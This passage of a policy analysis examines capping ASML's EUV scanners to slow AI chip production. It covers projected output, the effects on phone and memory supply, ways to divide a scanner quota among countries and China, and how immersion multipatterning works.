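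| Upgrades | NXE:3800Es go from 220 to 230 wafers an hour | 1.02 | Every model gains 18% | 1.18 |
| Time in use | Productive share rises from 67% to 70% | 1.05 | Productive share rises to 80%, availability from 90% to 93% | 1.24 |
| Resist dose | No change | 1.00 | Falls by a quarter | 1.20 |
| EUV passes per wafer | Rise from 20 to 22 | 0.91 | Fall from 20 to 18 | 1.11 |
| Yield | Small gain | 1.03 | Larger gain | 1.15 |
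| **Working chips of all kinds** | | **1.0** | | **2.2** |
| AI's share of capacity | 25% to 30% | 1.20 | 25% to 50% | 2.00 |
| **AI chips** | | **1.2** | | **4.5** |
| Computing per wafer | 14% more every two years | 1.4 | Doubles once through number formats and once through design and packaging | 4.0 |
| **AI computing power made per year** | | **1.7** | | **18** |

Spread evenly over five years, the growth looks like this:

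| Years after the freeze | AI chips made per year, low | High | Computing power made per year, low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 GW | 22 GW | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 23 GW | 30 GW | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 24 GW | 41 GW | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 25 GW | 55 GW | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 26 GW | 74 GW | 1.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 27 GW | 100 GW | 1.7 | 18 |

In the low case, extra EUV passes cancel out the gains in speed and yield, so the fleet makes no more working chips than before. In the high case, the fleet averages about 114 wafers an hour per scanner, up from 65. That is demanding but possible, since the best daily output reported in 2021 was already 104 an hour, on slower machines. Multiplying the factors overstates the high case somewhat, because a faster scanner gains less from a lower dose. But the high case also leaves out 1,000-watt sources fitted to old machines, which would raise the estimate.

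Even in the high case, a freeze would remove more than half of the AI chip output in the fifth year. Without a freeze, new scanners alone would raise yearly production from 22 to 52 gigawatts by then, and those scanners would benefit from the same improvements as existing ones. But the total would also be growing quickly for reasons other than new scanners.

### Which gains an agreement could limit

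Upgrades are the easiest to limit, because ASML has to supply them. The parties could treat each upgrade as a delivery that needs approval, whether it is hardware or software. The existing 1 per cent limit on throughput gains for certain DUV machines in China is a precedent. Inspectors could compare each scanner's software version with the one listed in the register and time a batch of test wafers.

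Repairs would complicate the rule. ASML improves its parts over time and may stop making the old ones, so a replacement light source could be more powerful than the original. The agreement could let ASML fit the new part but require the company to use software to keep the scanner within its registered throughput. The same rule could cover changes that let a High-NA scanner take larger masks.

A limit on EUV passes would also cover busier scanners, better pellicles and more sensitive resists, since all three raise output by adding passes. Banning these improvements individually would be impractical, and banning better maintenance would make the machines less safe and more wasteful. No rule about scanners could stop a fab from improving its yield, which companies keep secret, or from redesigning a process to use fewer passes. To limit AI's share of production, the parties would have to count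 finished AI chips or inspect customers' orders. Gains from chip design, number formats and packaging would require separate limits on the chips themselves, though developers could adopt some shorter number formats on chips they already own.

In the high case, a ban on upgrades alone would reduce the eighteenfold increase in computing power to fifteenfold. Holding EUV passes at today's level would reduce it to about tenfold. Even if the parties also froze yield and the number of passes per wafer, production would rise eightfold because of AI's larger share and better chips.

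The parties could instead lower the cap each year to offset the gains they could not control. To keep yearly production of AI computing power flat, they would have to retire about 31 of the 314 scanners in the first year in the low case and about 138 in the high case. Owners would retire their slowest machines, so the actual number needed would be higher in both cases.

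## What a cap would do to phones, computers and memory

Retiring scanners each year to hold AI computing power flat would also remove capacity used to make processors for phones, laptops and servers. If AI companies outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity, phones could become scarce while the output of AI chips hardly fell. Something similar happened in the memory market in 2026, when demand from AI rose sharply and supply barely grew.

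### Which chips need EUV

TSMC's 3-nanometre process was at first used mainly for phone and PC chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Apple's A17 to A19 iPhone processors and M3 to M5 Mac chips among the chips made with it, along with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and MediaTek's Dimensity processors for Android phones. Server CPUs, the general-purpose processors in data centres, compete for the same capacity. I/O Fund, an investors' website, gives Arm's AGI CPU, Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 as examples.

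| Product | Usual process | EUV passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 3 to 5 nanometres | About 12 to 25 |
| Server CPUs | 3 to 5 nanometres | About 12 to 25 |
| Processors for expensive phones and PCs | 3 to 5 nanometres | About 12 to 25 |
| Processors for cheap phones | 6 to 12 nanometres | Few or none |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and recent ordinary DRAM | Recent DRAM generations | About 5 |
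| Older DRAM, including most DDR4 | Older DRAM generations | Few or none |
| Flash storage (NAND) | Its own process | None |
| Most car and industrial chips | 28 nanometres or coarser | None |

Most chips in cars and industrial machines control motors, convert power or read sensors. They gain little from finer features, so their makers use old, cheap processes, and an EUV cap would not affect them directly. The main exceptions in cars are driver-assistance computers and their DRAM. Carmakers already compete with data centres for memory. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the chief executive of Karma Automotive, a small Californian carmaker, flew to South Korea four times in six months to meet a supplier.

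### AI's share of EUV passes

Nobody publishes how EUV passes divide between products, so any figure for AI's share is built from other estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. That share has since grown quickly as new accelerators have moved to 3 nanometres. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. For memory, TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, cites an estimate that AI would use nearly 20 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026.

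The table combines these figures. Logic's 70 per cent share of all passes is a rough guess based on who owns the scanners, and the split between 3-nanometre and other logic is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic's share of all EUV passes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3-nanometre share of logic passes | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| AI's share of 3-nanometre passes | 60% | 60% | 60% |
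| AI's share of other logic passes | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| AI's share of DRAM passes | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| **AI's share of all EUV passes** | **21%** | **31%** | **49%** |

The high figure for DRAM comes from the market-research firm IDC, which estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of DRAM and NAND capacity (reported in Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Some of those agreements are presumably with phone and PC makers, so AI's own share should be lower.

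AI therefore probably accounts for between a fifth and a half of EUV passes in 2026. The earlier projections used a quarter, which is near the bottom of this range. If AI's share of 3-nanometre output reaches 86 per cent in 2027 and nothing else changes, the middle estimate rises to 40 per cent. The low case of the five-year projection, in which AI's share takes five years to reach 30 per cent, now looks too cautious.

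Under a freeze, any growth in AI's share of EUV passes would leave fewer for all other products. If AI's share doubled from 31 to 62 per cent, the number left would fall by 45 per cent.

### Who loses when wafers run short

AI buyers can pay much more for wafers than phone makers can before they have to cut back. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* finds that logic dies make up only 13 to 14 per cent of what AI chip designers spend on components, while HBM makes up 63 per cent. If the price of logic wafers doubled, the components of an AI chip would cost only about 14 per cent more. Makers of mid-range phones have thin profit margins, and their customers will often keep their old phones if new ones cost too much.

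In an invented example, a fab can make at most 100,000 wafers a year. It sells 30,000 to AI buyers and 70,000 to phone makers, at 20,000 dollars each. AI buyers then want 60,000 at that price. For every 1,000 dollars added to the price, phone makers buy 2,000 fewer wafers and AI buyers 500 fewer. The price rises until the two groups together want only 100,000 wafers.

| | Price | AI wafers | Phone wafers |
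|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI demand doubles | $20,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| After, if the fab can expand | $20,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| After, with output capped at 100,000 | $32,000 | 54,000 | 46,000 |
| After, with output capped at 90,000 | $36,000 | 52,000 | 38,000 |

Compared with expansion, a cap of 100,000 wafers leaves the market with 30,000 fewer, and phone makers lose 24,000 of those. AI production still grows by 80 per cent, instead of 100. Lowering the cap by another 10,000 wafers takes 8,000 from phone makers and 2,000 from AI buyers.

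The four-to-one split depends entirely on how strongly each group reacts to the price. As cheaper phones disappeared, the remaining phone makers would be selling expensive models and would give up wafers less readily, so AI buyers would bear more of any further cut.

Real fabs also shift capacity more slowly than this. Moving a chip design to a new process takes more than a year, and TSMC values its long-standing customers. Patel doubts that TSMC would remove Apple from its 2-nanometre process to make room for AI chips. He expects AI companies to pay in advance for new capacity, while Apple gets slightly less than it orders and its share shrinks as total capacity grows. A cap would leave TSMC with little new capacity to sell, so AI companies could get more wafers only by taking them from existing customers.

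### The memory shortage of 2026

DRAM supply was nearly fixed in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that in the third quarter DRAM makers shipped only about 4 per cent more bits than a year before, but their revenue rose 369 per cent. The average bit therefore cost about four and a half times as much (4.69 / 1.04). The price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

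HBM intensifies the competition for memory because, according to TrendForce, a gigabyte of it uses four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. One Nvidia Rubin accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. The manufacturing capacity used for that HBM could instead make 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 96 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

Sales of the cheapest products fell most, as in the invented example. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) counts 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter. An earlier forecast, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), reports that sales of phones under 100 dollars had fallen by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter. The forecast was for Android shipments to fall by 24.3 per cent over the year and iPhone shipments by only 1.3 per cent. By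 December, according to Gangwar, IDC expected only 180 million phones under 200 dollars in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

| IDC's December forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PCs shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026) gives the 2026 totals for phones and their average price. The rise in that average overstates how much more people pay for the same phone, since the average also rises when cheap models disappear. But individual products did get more expensive. Apple raised MacBook prices by 100 to 500 dollars, and the same Xbox cost a third more than a year earlier. The drop in phone sales is smaller than some predicted. In March, Patel expected about 800 million phones in 2026 and 500 to 600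 million in 2027.

The memory shortage also freed logic capacity for AI chips. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) describes the resulting fall in phone processor shipments. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis calls the phone industry a "release valve" because TSMC can make AI chips on the 3-nanometre wafers that phone makers no longer need.

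### How much of the shortage AI caused

The shortage had several causes. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, Patel explains, so when demand rose they had no room for more equipment. IDC (2026) also blamed the US–Iran war for higher oil and transport costs. In December it added more expensive capacitors and processors and a weaker economy, according to IT之家. Some buyers worsened the shortage by hoarding. Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of flash drives, borrowed money to buy chips whenever they became available.

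AI demand was still probably the main cause of the price rise. A weak economy or expensive transport would reduce phone sales, but lower sales should also reduce the price of memory, and the price of DRAM more than quadrupled. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 per cent in the third quarter while the total supply of memory bits rose slightly, so other buyers, mostly data centres, must have taken the memory that phones and PCs no longer used. That memory was less than 20 per cent of what phones and PCs had used, because the cheap phones that were no longer sold contained little of it. If the memory makers had kept building fabs after 2023, AI's growth would have raised prices much less.

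A lack of EUV scanners did not cause the 2026 shortage. Patel says memory makers lacked space for new machines, and flash storage, which fabs make without EUV, also became scarce. The shortage is good evidence of who loses when supply cannot grow, but it doesn't show how large the losses from an EUV cap would be.

But a freeze on scanners could prolong the shortage. Memory makers are now buying equipment for fabs due to open from late 2027, and they accounted for half of ASML's revenue from new and refurbished machines in the first quarter of 2026, according to heise online. Hindustan Times cites a forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. If ASML stopped delivering in 2027, some of those fabs would open without enough EUV scanners and would have to print more layers with older machines.

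### Directing the limit at AI chips

An agreement could protect other buyers by dividing capacity according to what the chips are for. An end-use quota might, for example, let a fab use no more than 30 per cent of its EUV passes for AI chips. The scanner's job recipe identifies the mask, so a sealed counter could count the passes made with each mask, and the fab would declare which product each mask was for. To check the declarations, inspectors would pick some masks at random, compare their patterns with finished chips under a microscope and follow a few batches of wafers to the packaging plant. The inspectors would learn who the fab's customers were and how much each one ordered, information that chipmakers guard far more closely than the number of their scanners.

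The parties would also have to agree on what an AI chip is. Server CPUs run both websites and AI data centres, gaming graphics cards can run AI models, and phone processors contain circuits for AI. A performance limit would encourage companies to design chips that fall just below it, as Nvidia has done with its accelerators to comply with American export rules.

A strict quota would also make cheating profitable. In the example above, if the agreement limited AI to 30,000 wafers, phone makers could keep buying their 70,000 at 20,000 dollars each. But AI buyers would pay 80,000 dollars for one more wafer, so the fab could earn an extra 60,000 dollars by labelling an AI wafer as a phone wafer.

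AI chips would be easier to limit after they leave the wafer fab. Most AI accelerators need HBM and advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins the processor and its memory on one base. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 per cent of HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic. Inspectors could count the HBM stacks entering a packaging plant and the finished accelerators leaving it without seeing any masks or wafer recipes, and would have little need to enter the wafer fabs.

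Designers could try to avoid such a limit by using ordinary memory, but it would deliver data much more slowly. By Patel's figures, one HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the chip's edge delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth as much. Chips that keep their data in memory on the processor also avoid HBM, but each holds so little that a large model needs many of them. If a direct limit on AI chips worked well, a scanner cap would matter mainly as a safeguard, since it would slow any state that left the agreement and tried to expand production.

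Another remedy, exempting memory makers' scanners from the cap, would help phone and PC buyers. But memory takes about two-fifths of the EUV passes for a gigawatt of AI chips, and HBM comes from much the same production lines as ordinary DRAM. A memory maker could use its exempt scanners for phone memory and free the others for HBM. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit HBM separately. Inspectors could look for the equipment that cuts vertical connections through HBM chips and stacks them, since ordinary DRAM seldom needs that equipment. They would also have to make sure that Samsung, which makes both memory and processors, did not move exempt scanners to its processor lines. The register would record such a move, and Patel says a memory fab can't switch to making logic chips quickly.

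The need for an exemption may fade in the 2030s. Memory makers plan to build DRAM cells in many layers, as they already do with flash storage, and Patel expects this to greatly increase the number of bits produced per EUV pass.

### Whether the cost is acceptable

Supporters of a cap can reply that slowing a dangerous technology matters more than keeping phones cheap, and that most people can keep a phone for another year. The fall in shipments has also hurt the phone industry less than it might seem, since IDC expects the industry's revenue to rise by 1.9 per cent in 2027. AI demand pushed up prices in 2026 without any cap, so a limit that held AI production down could leave phone buyers better off than they are now.

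This reply is convincing only if AI chip production falls. In the worked example, phone makers lose a third of their wafers under a cap without a quota, while AI buyers end up only 10 per cent short of what they would otherwise have had. A government that believed advanced AI could be catastrophic might accept even that, but it could get a much larger slowdown with less harm to phone buyers by limiting AI chips directly.

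A cap could also raise costs for people in emerging markets, many of whom can only use the internet on a cheap phone. They would have little say in an agreement between the United States, China and a few chipmaking countries. IDC expects phone sales in emerging markets to fall by more than 20 per cent in 2026. The parties could charge AI companies for their share of the quota and use the money to keep basic phones affordable.

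Some users cannot wait or pay more. W5 Technologies, which makes military communications equipment in Arizona, learned in 2026 that its supplier had given its servers to a "more important order", according to Hindustan Times. Hospitals and power companies could face the same problem, so an agreement would need to reserve some capacity for them. Buyers can also postpone purchases only until their old phones and computers need replacing. IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, but a cap could last much longer.

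## Sharing out a limited number of new scanners

ASML already cannot meet demand for EUV scanners, so it must decide which customers wait. A cap would make the shortage far worse, and governments, rather than ASML, would have to decide who waits.

### The queue in 2026

ASML recorded 44 Low-NA sales in 2025. *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs) reports that the company expected to build at least 60 scanners in 2026. In its first-quarter interview, ASML (2026) thought it could build at least 80 in 2027 if customers wanted them. By July, it had raised these figures to 65 for 2026 and 85 for 2027.

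| Year | Low-NA scanners | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | Deliveries under way |
| 2027 | about 85 | Nearly complete in July |
| 2028 | about 110, perhaps a dozen more | A large number in July, but fewer than 110 |
| 2029 and 2030 | No published plan | Some customers want to order |

A Reuters report carried by KSL in September said the existing EUV machines were almost sold out through 2027. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports a possible dozen extra scanners for 2028, and Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports interest in later years. The new machines will also be faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that delivering 30 per cent more scanners in 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, according to Benzinga's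 *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Techzine's *ASML verwacht eerste High-NA EUV-chips binnen enkele maanden* (2026) reports that SK Hynix signed a deal with ASML worth 8 billion dollars. That would buy about 31 Low-NA scanners at this year's average price, if it all went on them.

ASML has published no rule for choosing between customers. Its managers describe a continuing negotiation in which customers revise their forecasts and ASML tries to match them. KSL reports that Dassen summed up one recent conversation with a major customer as "Can you give me more? Can you give it to me fast?" Ordering early evidently helps, and so does having cash, because ASML now demands sizeable down payments, according to Khaleej Times.

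Dassen told investors that the strong market gives ASML more room to raise prices, and the company expects to benefit from increases in 2027 and 2028. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, reports that the increases could cost TSMC billions.

Any cap would have to deal with the orders already placed. If the parties let ASML deliver all 85 scanners planned for 2027, the fleet of 314 would grow by more than a quarter before the limit took effect. If they cancelled those orders, ASML would lose about 20 billion euros in sales, and chipmakers would be left with half-equipped fabs. The parties could compromise by honouring only orders placed before a past date. A future date would lead every chipmaker to order as many scanners as it could before then.

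### Five ways to divide a quota

Under a **replacement-only** rule, an owner could receive a new scanner only after destroying an old one. This is the easiest rule to explain. Existing owners would like it, above all TSMC, which bought large numbers of scanners early and so has many slow ones to replace. Companies with no scanners would refuse it, because they could enter only by buying an old machine to scrap, and its price would soon include the value of the right to replace it.

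As under any cap on numbers, owners could replace slow machines with fast ones. Replacing an estimated 95 NXE:3400s with NXE:3800Fs would raise the fleet's rated throughput by about a quarter, so the parties would have to match the throughput of old and new machines, not just count them. They would also have to exclude derelict scanners from replacement, because owners would otherwise have a reason to keep a machine that had stood idle for years just to claim a new one.

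The parties could allow a few extra scanners each year and divide them in proportion to each country's existing fleet. Taiwan would gain the most. South Korea would probably object, since it has perhaps 29 per cent of the scanners but accounted for 47 per cent of ASML's recent sales outside China. Japan would object on behalf of its start-up Rapidus, and China's share would be zero. Owners could inflate their shares by counting scanners still in crates or bringing retired ones back into the count, so the baseline date matters as much here as it does for orders.

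**Equal national shares** favour countries that have few scanners or none, but some of these countries have nobody to use a new one. ASML sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. This presumably refers to new machines, because the company's half-year accounts still show some European revenue. A European permit would therefore go unused unless Europe could sell it, and then the rule would mostly give governments money.

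Taiwan would resist a rule that gave it the same share as countries without a chip industry, and China would resist any wording that treated Taiwan as a nation. States would also have a reason to join just to claim a share. A multinational company could apply in several countries at once. Samsung, for example, has fabs in both South Korea and Texas.

**Auctioning permits** would send them to whoever could earn the most from a scanner, which at present means makers of AI chips and memory. That is awkward for an agreement meant to slow AI. Smaller chipmakers would object, as would governments that see scanners as a national security matter and do not want rivals to buy them.

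A permit auction would have only about five large buyers, who could secretly agree to keep prices low. A rich buyer could also buy permits just to keep machines from its competitors. To reduce these risks, the parties could set a minimum price, limit how many permits one bidder could win, and cancel any permit not used within two years.

ASML could also take most of the money that a permit auction is meant to raise for the public. Suppose a chipmaker would pay up to 500 million euros for a scanner that ASML sells for 231 million. The permit is then worth up to 269 million. If ASML raised its price to 400 million, the permit would be worth at most 100 million. The winner would pay the same total, but more of it would go to ASML and less to the public. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the scanner's price before selling permits. If permits were free, ASML could still raise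 its price, but the chipmaker would lose the money instead of the public.

**Priority by end use.** The parties could give new scanners first to fabs that promised to make phone processors, ordinary memory or chips for hospitals. Phone makers and poorer countries would gain, while AI companies and the American government would probably object. A fab could easily evade the promise by moving its phone chips to the new scanner and using the old one for AI chips. The rule would therefore have to cover all the scanners in the fab, which brings back the problem of inspecting masks and customers' orders.

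### Twelve scanners under three rules

Suppose the parties allow 12 new Low-NA scanners a year, about a seventh of what ASML plans to deliver in 2027. At 230 wafers an hour each, these scanners would add about 5 per cent a year to the fleet's rated throughput.

The fleet numbers in the table are estimates based on TSMC's claim to own just over half the world's scanners, and those for Taiwan and South Korea could be wrong by several dozen. The auction column assumes permits would go where ASML's sales outside China went in the first half of 2026, which is only a rough guide to who would bid most.

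| Place | Estimated fleet | By existing fleet | Equal shares | Auction without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 165 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 92 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| United States | 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Europe | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The zeros for Japan and Europe in the fleet column come from rounding. If the parties carried fractions over from year to year, Japan and Europe would each receive about one scanner every three years. China's share is exactly zero, so it would never receive one.

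The United States gets two scanners under every rule, so its choice among them would depend mainly on what others received. Taiwan and South Korea would disagree more sharply, since Taiwan does best under the fleet rule and South Korea under an auction.

In an auction open to China, a government that valued scanners for strategic reasons could outbid companies that had to make a profit, and might win all 12. Limiting any one country to a quarter of the permits would hold China to three, but it would also halve South Korea's share.

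Under all three rules, ASML would lose about 17 billion euros a year at current prices by selling 12 scanners instead of 85. It would have to charge seven times as much for each machine to make up the difference. It would still earn money from service, and from upgrades unless the agreement limited those too.

### What China might accept

Under a cap based on existing fleets, China would have to agree to go without EUV scanners, which other countries already stop it from buying. It would still gain something, because the cap would slow its rivals. A limit on American computing power might be enough for China to accept a few inspections, but it would want far more before it stopped building its own EUV machine.

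The most direct offer would be to supply China with scanners under inspection. ASML might deliver two a year to a fab where inspectors could read the scanners' counters and watch the doors, and where ASML's engineers would exchange worn parts for new ones. In return, China would declare its own EUV programme and count any machine it built against its share. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology.

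After five years China would have ten scanners. At Patel's rate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, those ten could supply about 3 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else, compared with 90 for the 314 scanners in use today. China would still need to master the rest of the chipmaking process, so its early output would be lower.

The greater danger is that Chinese engineers would learn how to run the scanners. Inspectors could stop them from dismantling the machines but couldn't prevent this. If China left the agreement, it would keep the machines, and losing ASML's servicing would stop them only gradually. Delivering one scanner at a time, each after a year without violations, would limit the harm but not eliminate it.

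Alternatively, the parties could offer a **guaranteed supply of chips**. The frozen fleet might make 22 gigawatts of AI chips each year. If foreign fabs reserved a tenth of that for China, it would get 2.2 gigawatts a year. That is three-quarters of what ten scanners could supply, and it could begin in the first year without transferring any machines. The guarantee could also cover phone and server processors, which would be less sensitive.

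China would probably object that a guarantee of chip deliveries means little if Washington can stop them overnight, and cite the US decision to cut off ZTE in 2018. A stockpile inside China would make the guarantee more credible. Stockpiling phone chips would do little harm, but a stockpile of AI chips is computing power that China could use the day it left the agreement.

The parties could also offer China secure access to older machines. This would appeal to the Dutch because it would protect ASML's sales. dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate that a complete ban on exporting immersion DUV scanners to China would put 16 per cent of ASML's revenue at risk. That is about 7 billion euros on the company's forecast for 2026. The offer would work only if the agreement did not also have to limit those machines.

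### What the other parties would object to

The United States would be the hardest to persuade. Its officials spent more than a year blocking the delivery of one scanner, so allowing China two a year would reverse their policy. Guaranteeing China a supply of AI chips would also require the United States to relax its export controls. It might still prefer to supply chips, because it could stop the supply more easily than it could recover a scanner.

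**Taiwan** would worry about its security as well as its market. Much of the world depends on TSMC's fabs, which gives other countries a reason to care what happens to the island, and scanners in China would slowly weaken that dependence. Taiwan would probably object less to chip deliveries, which would earn TSMC money without weakening it. Taiwan would also insist on speaking for itself in the negotiations.

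**South Korea** would fear for its memory makers, which would not want their Chinese competitors to have EUV. One possible compromise is to put the inspected scanners in a foreign-owned plant in China, such as SK Hynix's memory fab in Wuxi. A Korean company would run the machines, and Chinese buyers would get memory from the plant. China might object that the scanners would be on its soil but still under Korean control.

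**Japan** could get a smaller yearly share than China, although it is an American ally and has put public money into Rapidus. It would have some bargaining power because inspectors would need the sales records of its photoresist makers.

The **Netherlands** would lose most of ASML's new EUV sales and some control over its most important company. Dutch ministers have already disagreed about American motives. *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2024) reports that trade minister Reinette Klever called the latest restrictions purely a matter of security, while economy minister Dirk Beljaarts suspected "other interests". Sanne van der Lugt argued in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024) that American pressure on the company was a European problem, not just a Dutch one. The Dutch would probably want a vote on the quota and some compensation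 for ASML, perhaps from auction revenue. Twelve permits a year at 269 million euros each would raise about 3.2 billion euros, less than a fifth of the sales ASML would lose.

China's consent would also reduce the risk of a legal challenge. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export quotas but make exceptions for security. According to Leiden University's *Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC* (2023), Marhold, a trade lawyer at the university, thought the Dutch restrictions planned in 2023 most likely breached WTO rules and that China would contest them. A country that had agreed to a quota would have little reason to sue, though a country outside the agreement still could.

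A mixed rule is probably the easiest to negotiate. The parties could divide nine of the 12 scanners by existing fleet, reserve two for China under inspection and keep one for newcomers elsewhere. By the estimates above, Taiwan would get five, South Korea three and the United States one. Each would get one scanner a year fewer than under the pure fleet rule, a small loss if it brought inspectors into China. China should start receiving its two scanners only after those inspectors have seen its own EUV sites.

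### The Dutch debate over Terafab

In the summer of 2026, people in the Netherlands argued about which buyers deserved scanners, not how many each country should have. Elon Musk, who is planning a very large chip factory in Texas called Terafab, appeared with ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, at a company technology summit. Some employees objected on internal discussion boards. The Wynia's Week opinion piece *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte* called their reaction bewildering and argued that Musk could do more for ASML's success than the Dutch government.

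Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten took the opposite view in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. They wanted much wider export restrictions that would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to law-abiding organisations whose work on AI was safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, published in the trade magazine Bits&Chips on 9 July. He called their concerns justified and agreed that society was not preparing properly for AI's risks, but argued that only international agreements could set meaningful limits.

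Maheshwari and Barten's test suits Terafab better than it suits most of ASML's customers. Musk also runs an AI company, so the owner of the scanners and the developer of the AI would be closely linked. TSMC develops no frontier AI but makes chips for many companies that do. To apply the test to TSMC, Dutch officials would have to judge its customers, and often its customers' customers, and decide what counts as democratic control. They would also need to change the standing EU authorisation for exports to the United States, and the US government would surely object.

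The Dutch government can keep scanners from a particular buyer without an international agreement, as it has shown with China. But scanners for 2027 are nearly sold out, so a machine denied to Terafab would go to the next company in the queue, and Musk could still order chips from that company. Van Gerven is therefore right about slowing AI as a whole. Conditions on buyers would matter more under a cap, because refusing a machine could leave the country with one fewer. With a quota of one or two scanners a year, the United States would have to choose among Terafab, Intel, Micron and the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung.

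## Whether the cap must also cover immersion DUV scanners

A chipmaker that gets no EUV scanner under a quota could still order immersion scanners, of which ASML sold 131 in 2025. A fab can use them with multipatterning to print layers that would normally need EUV. Chinese fabs already do this, and a cap would give other chipmakers a reason to do the same.

### How multipatterning works

A single immersion exposure can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres, counting one line and the space beside it. The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre process repeats about every 40 nanometres.

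The simplest remedy is to print half the lines at a time, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch:

1. The fab covers the wafer with a hard film that will serve as a stencil. It prints every other line, 80 nanometres apart, and etches these lines into the film.
2. It strips off the resist and coats the wafer again.
3. It prints the missing lines with another mask, shifted by 40 nanometres, and etches them into the same film.
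4. It etches the combined pattern into the material underneath.

The weak point is overlay, which is how accurately the scanner places one pattern on top of another. If the lines and spaces are each meant to be 20 nanometres wide and the second mask lands 4 nanometres too far to the right, each of its lines has 24 nanometres of space on one side and only 16 on the other. Neighbouring wires may then touch or interfere. Using three or four masks adds more such errors to control.

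Spacer methods avoid most of this problem, because a deposited film sets the distance between the lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called the core, 80 nanometres apart and trims them to a width of 20.
2. It deposits a film 20 nanometres thick over everything, including the sides of the core.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides.
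4. It dissolves the core. Two thin walls remain for every printed line, so the walls repeat every 40 nanometres.

The fab can get four lines from each printed one by treating the walls as a new core and repeating the last three steps. But spacers produce only long parallel lines, joined in loops at the ends. The fab has to cut these into useful wires with further exposures, and each cut must line up with the pattern below. Spacer methods need fewer precise exposures than litho-etch-litho-etch, but more deposition and etching.

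### Thirty-four steps against nine

According to an often-quoted comparison, a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 patterning steps with immersion scanners and nine with EUV. ASML used these numbers in presentations in the mid-2010s, when it was trying to persuade chipmakers to buy EUV scanners and nobody was yet making 7-nanometre chips in volume.

The numbers are believable for the finest layers. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that an immersion fab must expose about a dozen critical layers two or four times each. That makes roughly 24 to 48 exposures, and 34 is near the middle of that range.

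The difference is smaller across the whole chip. If EUV replaces 34 of 80 steps with nine, the total falls to 55, so the immersion version needs only about 45 per cent more steps. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the immersion version uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and its later versions used EUV for only four or five layers.

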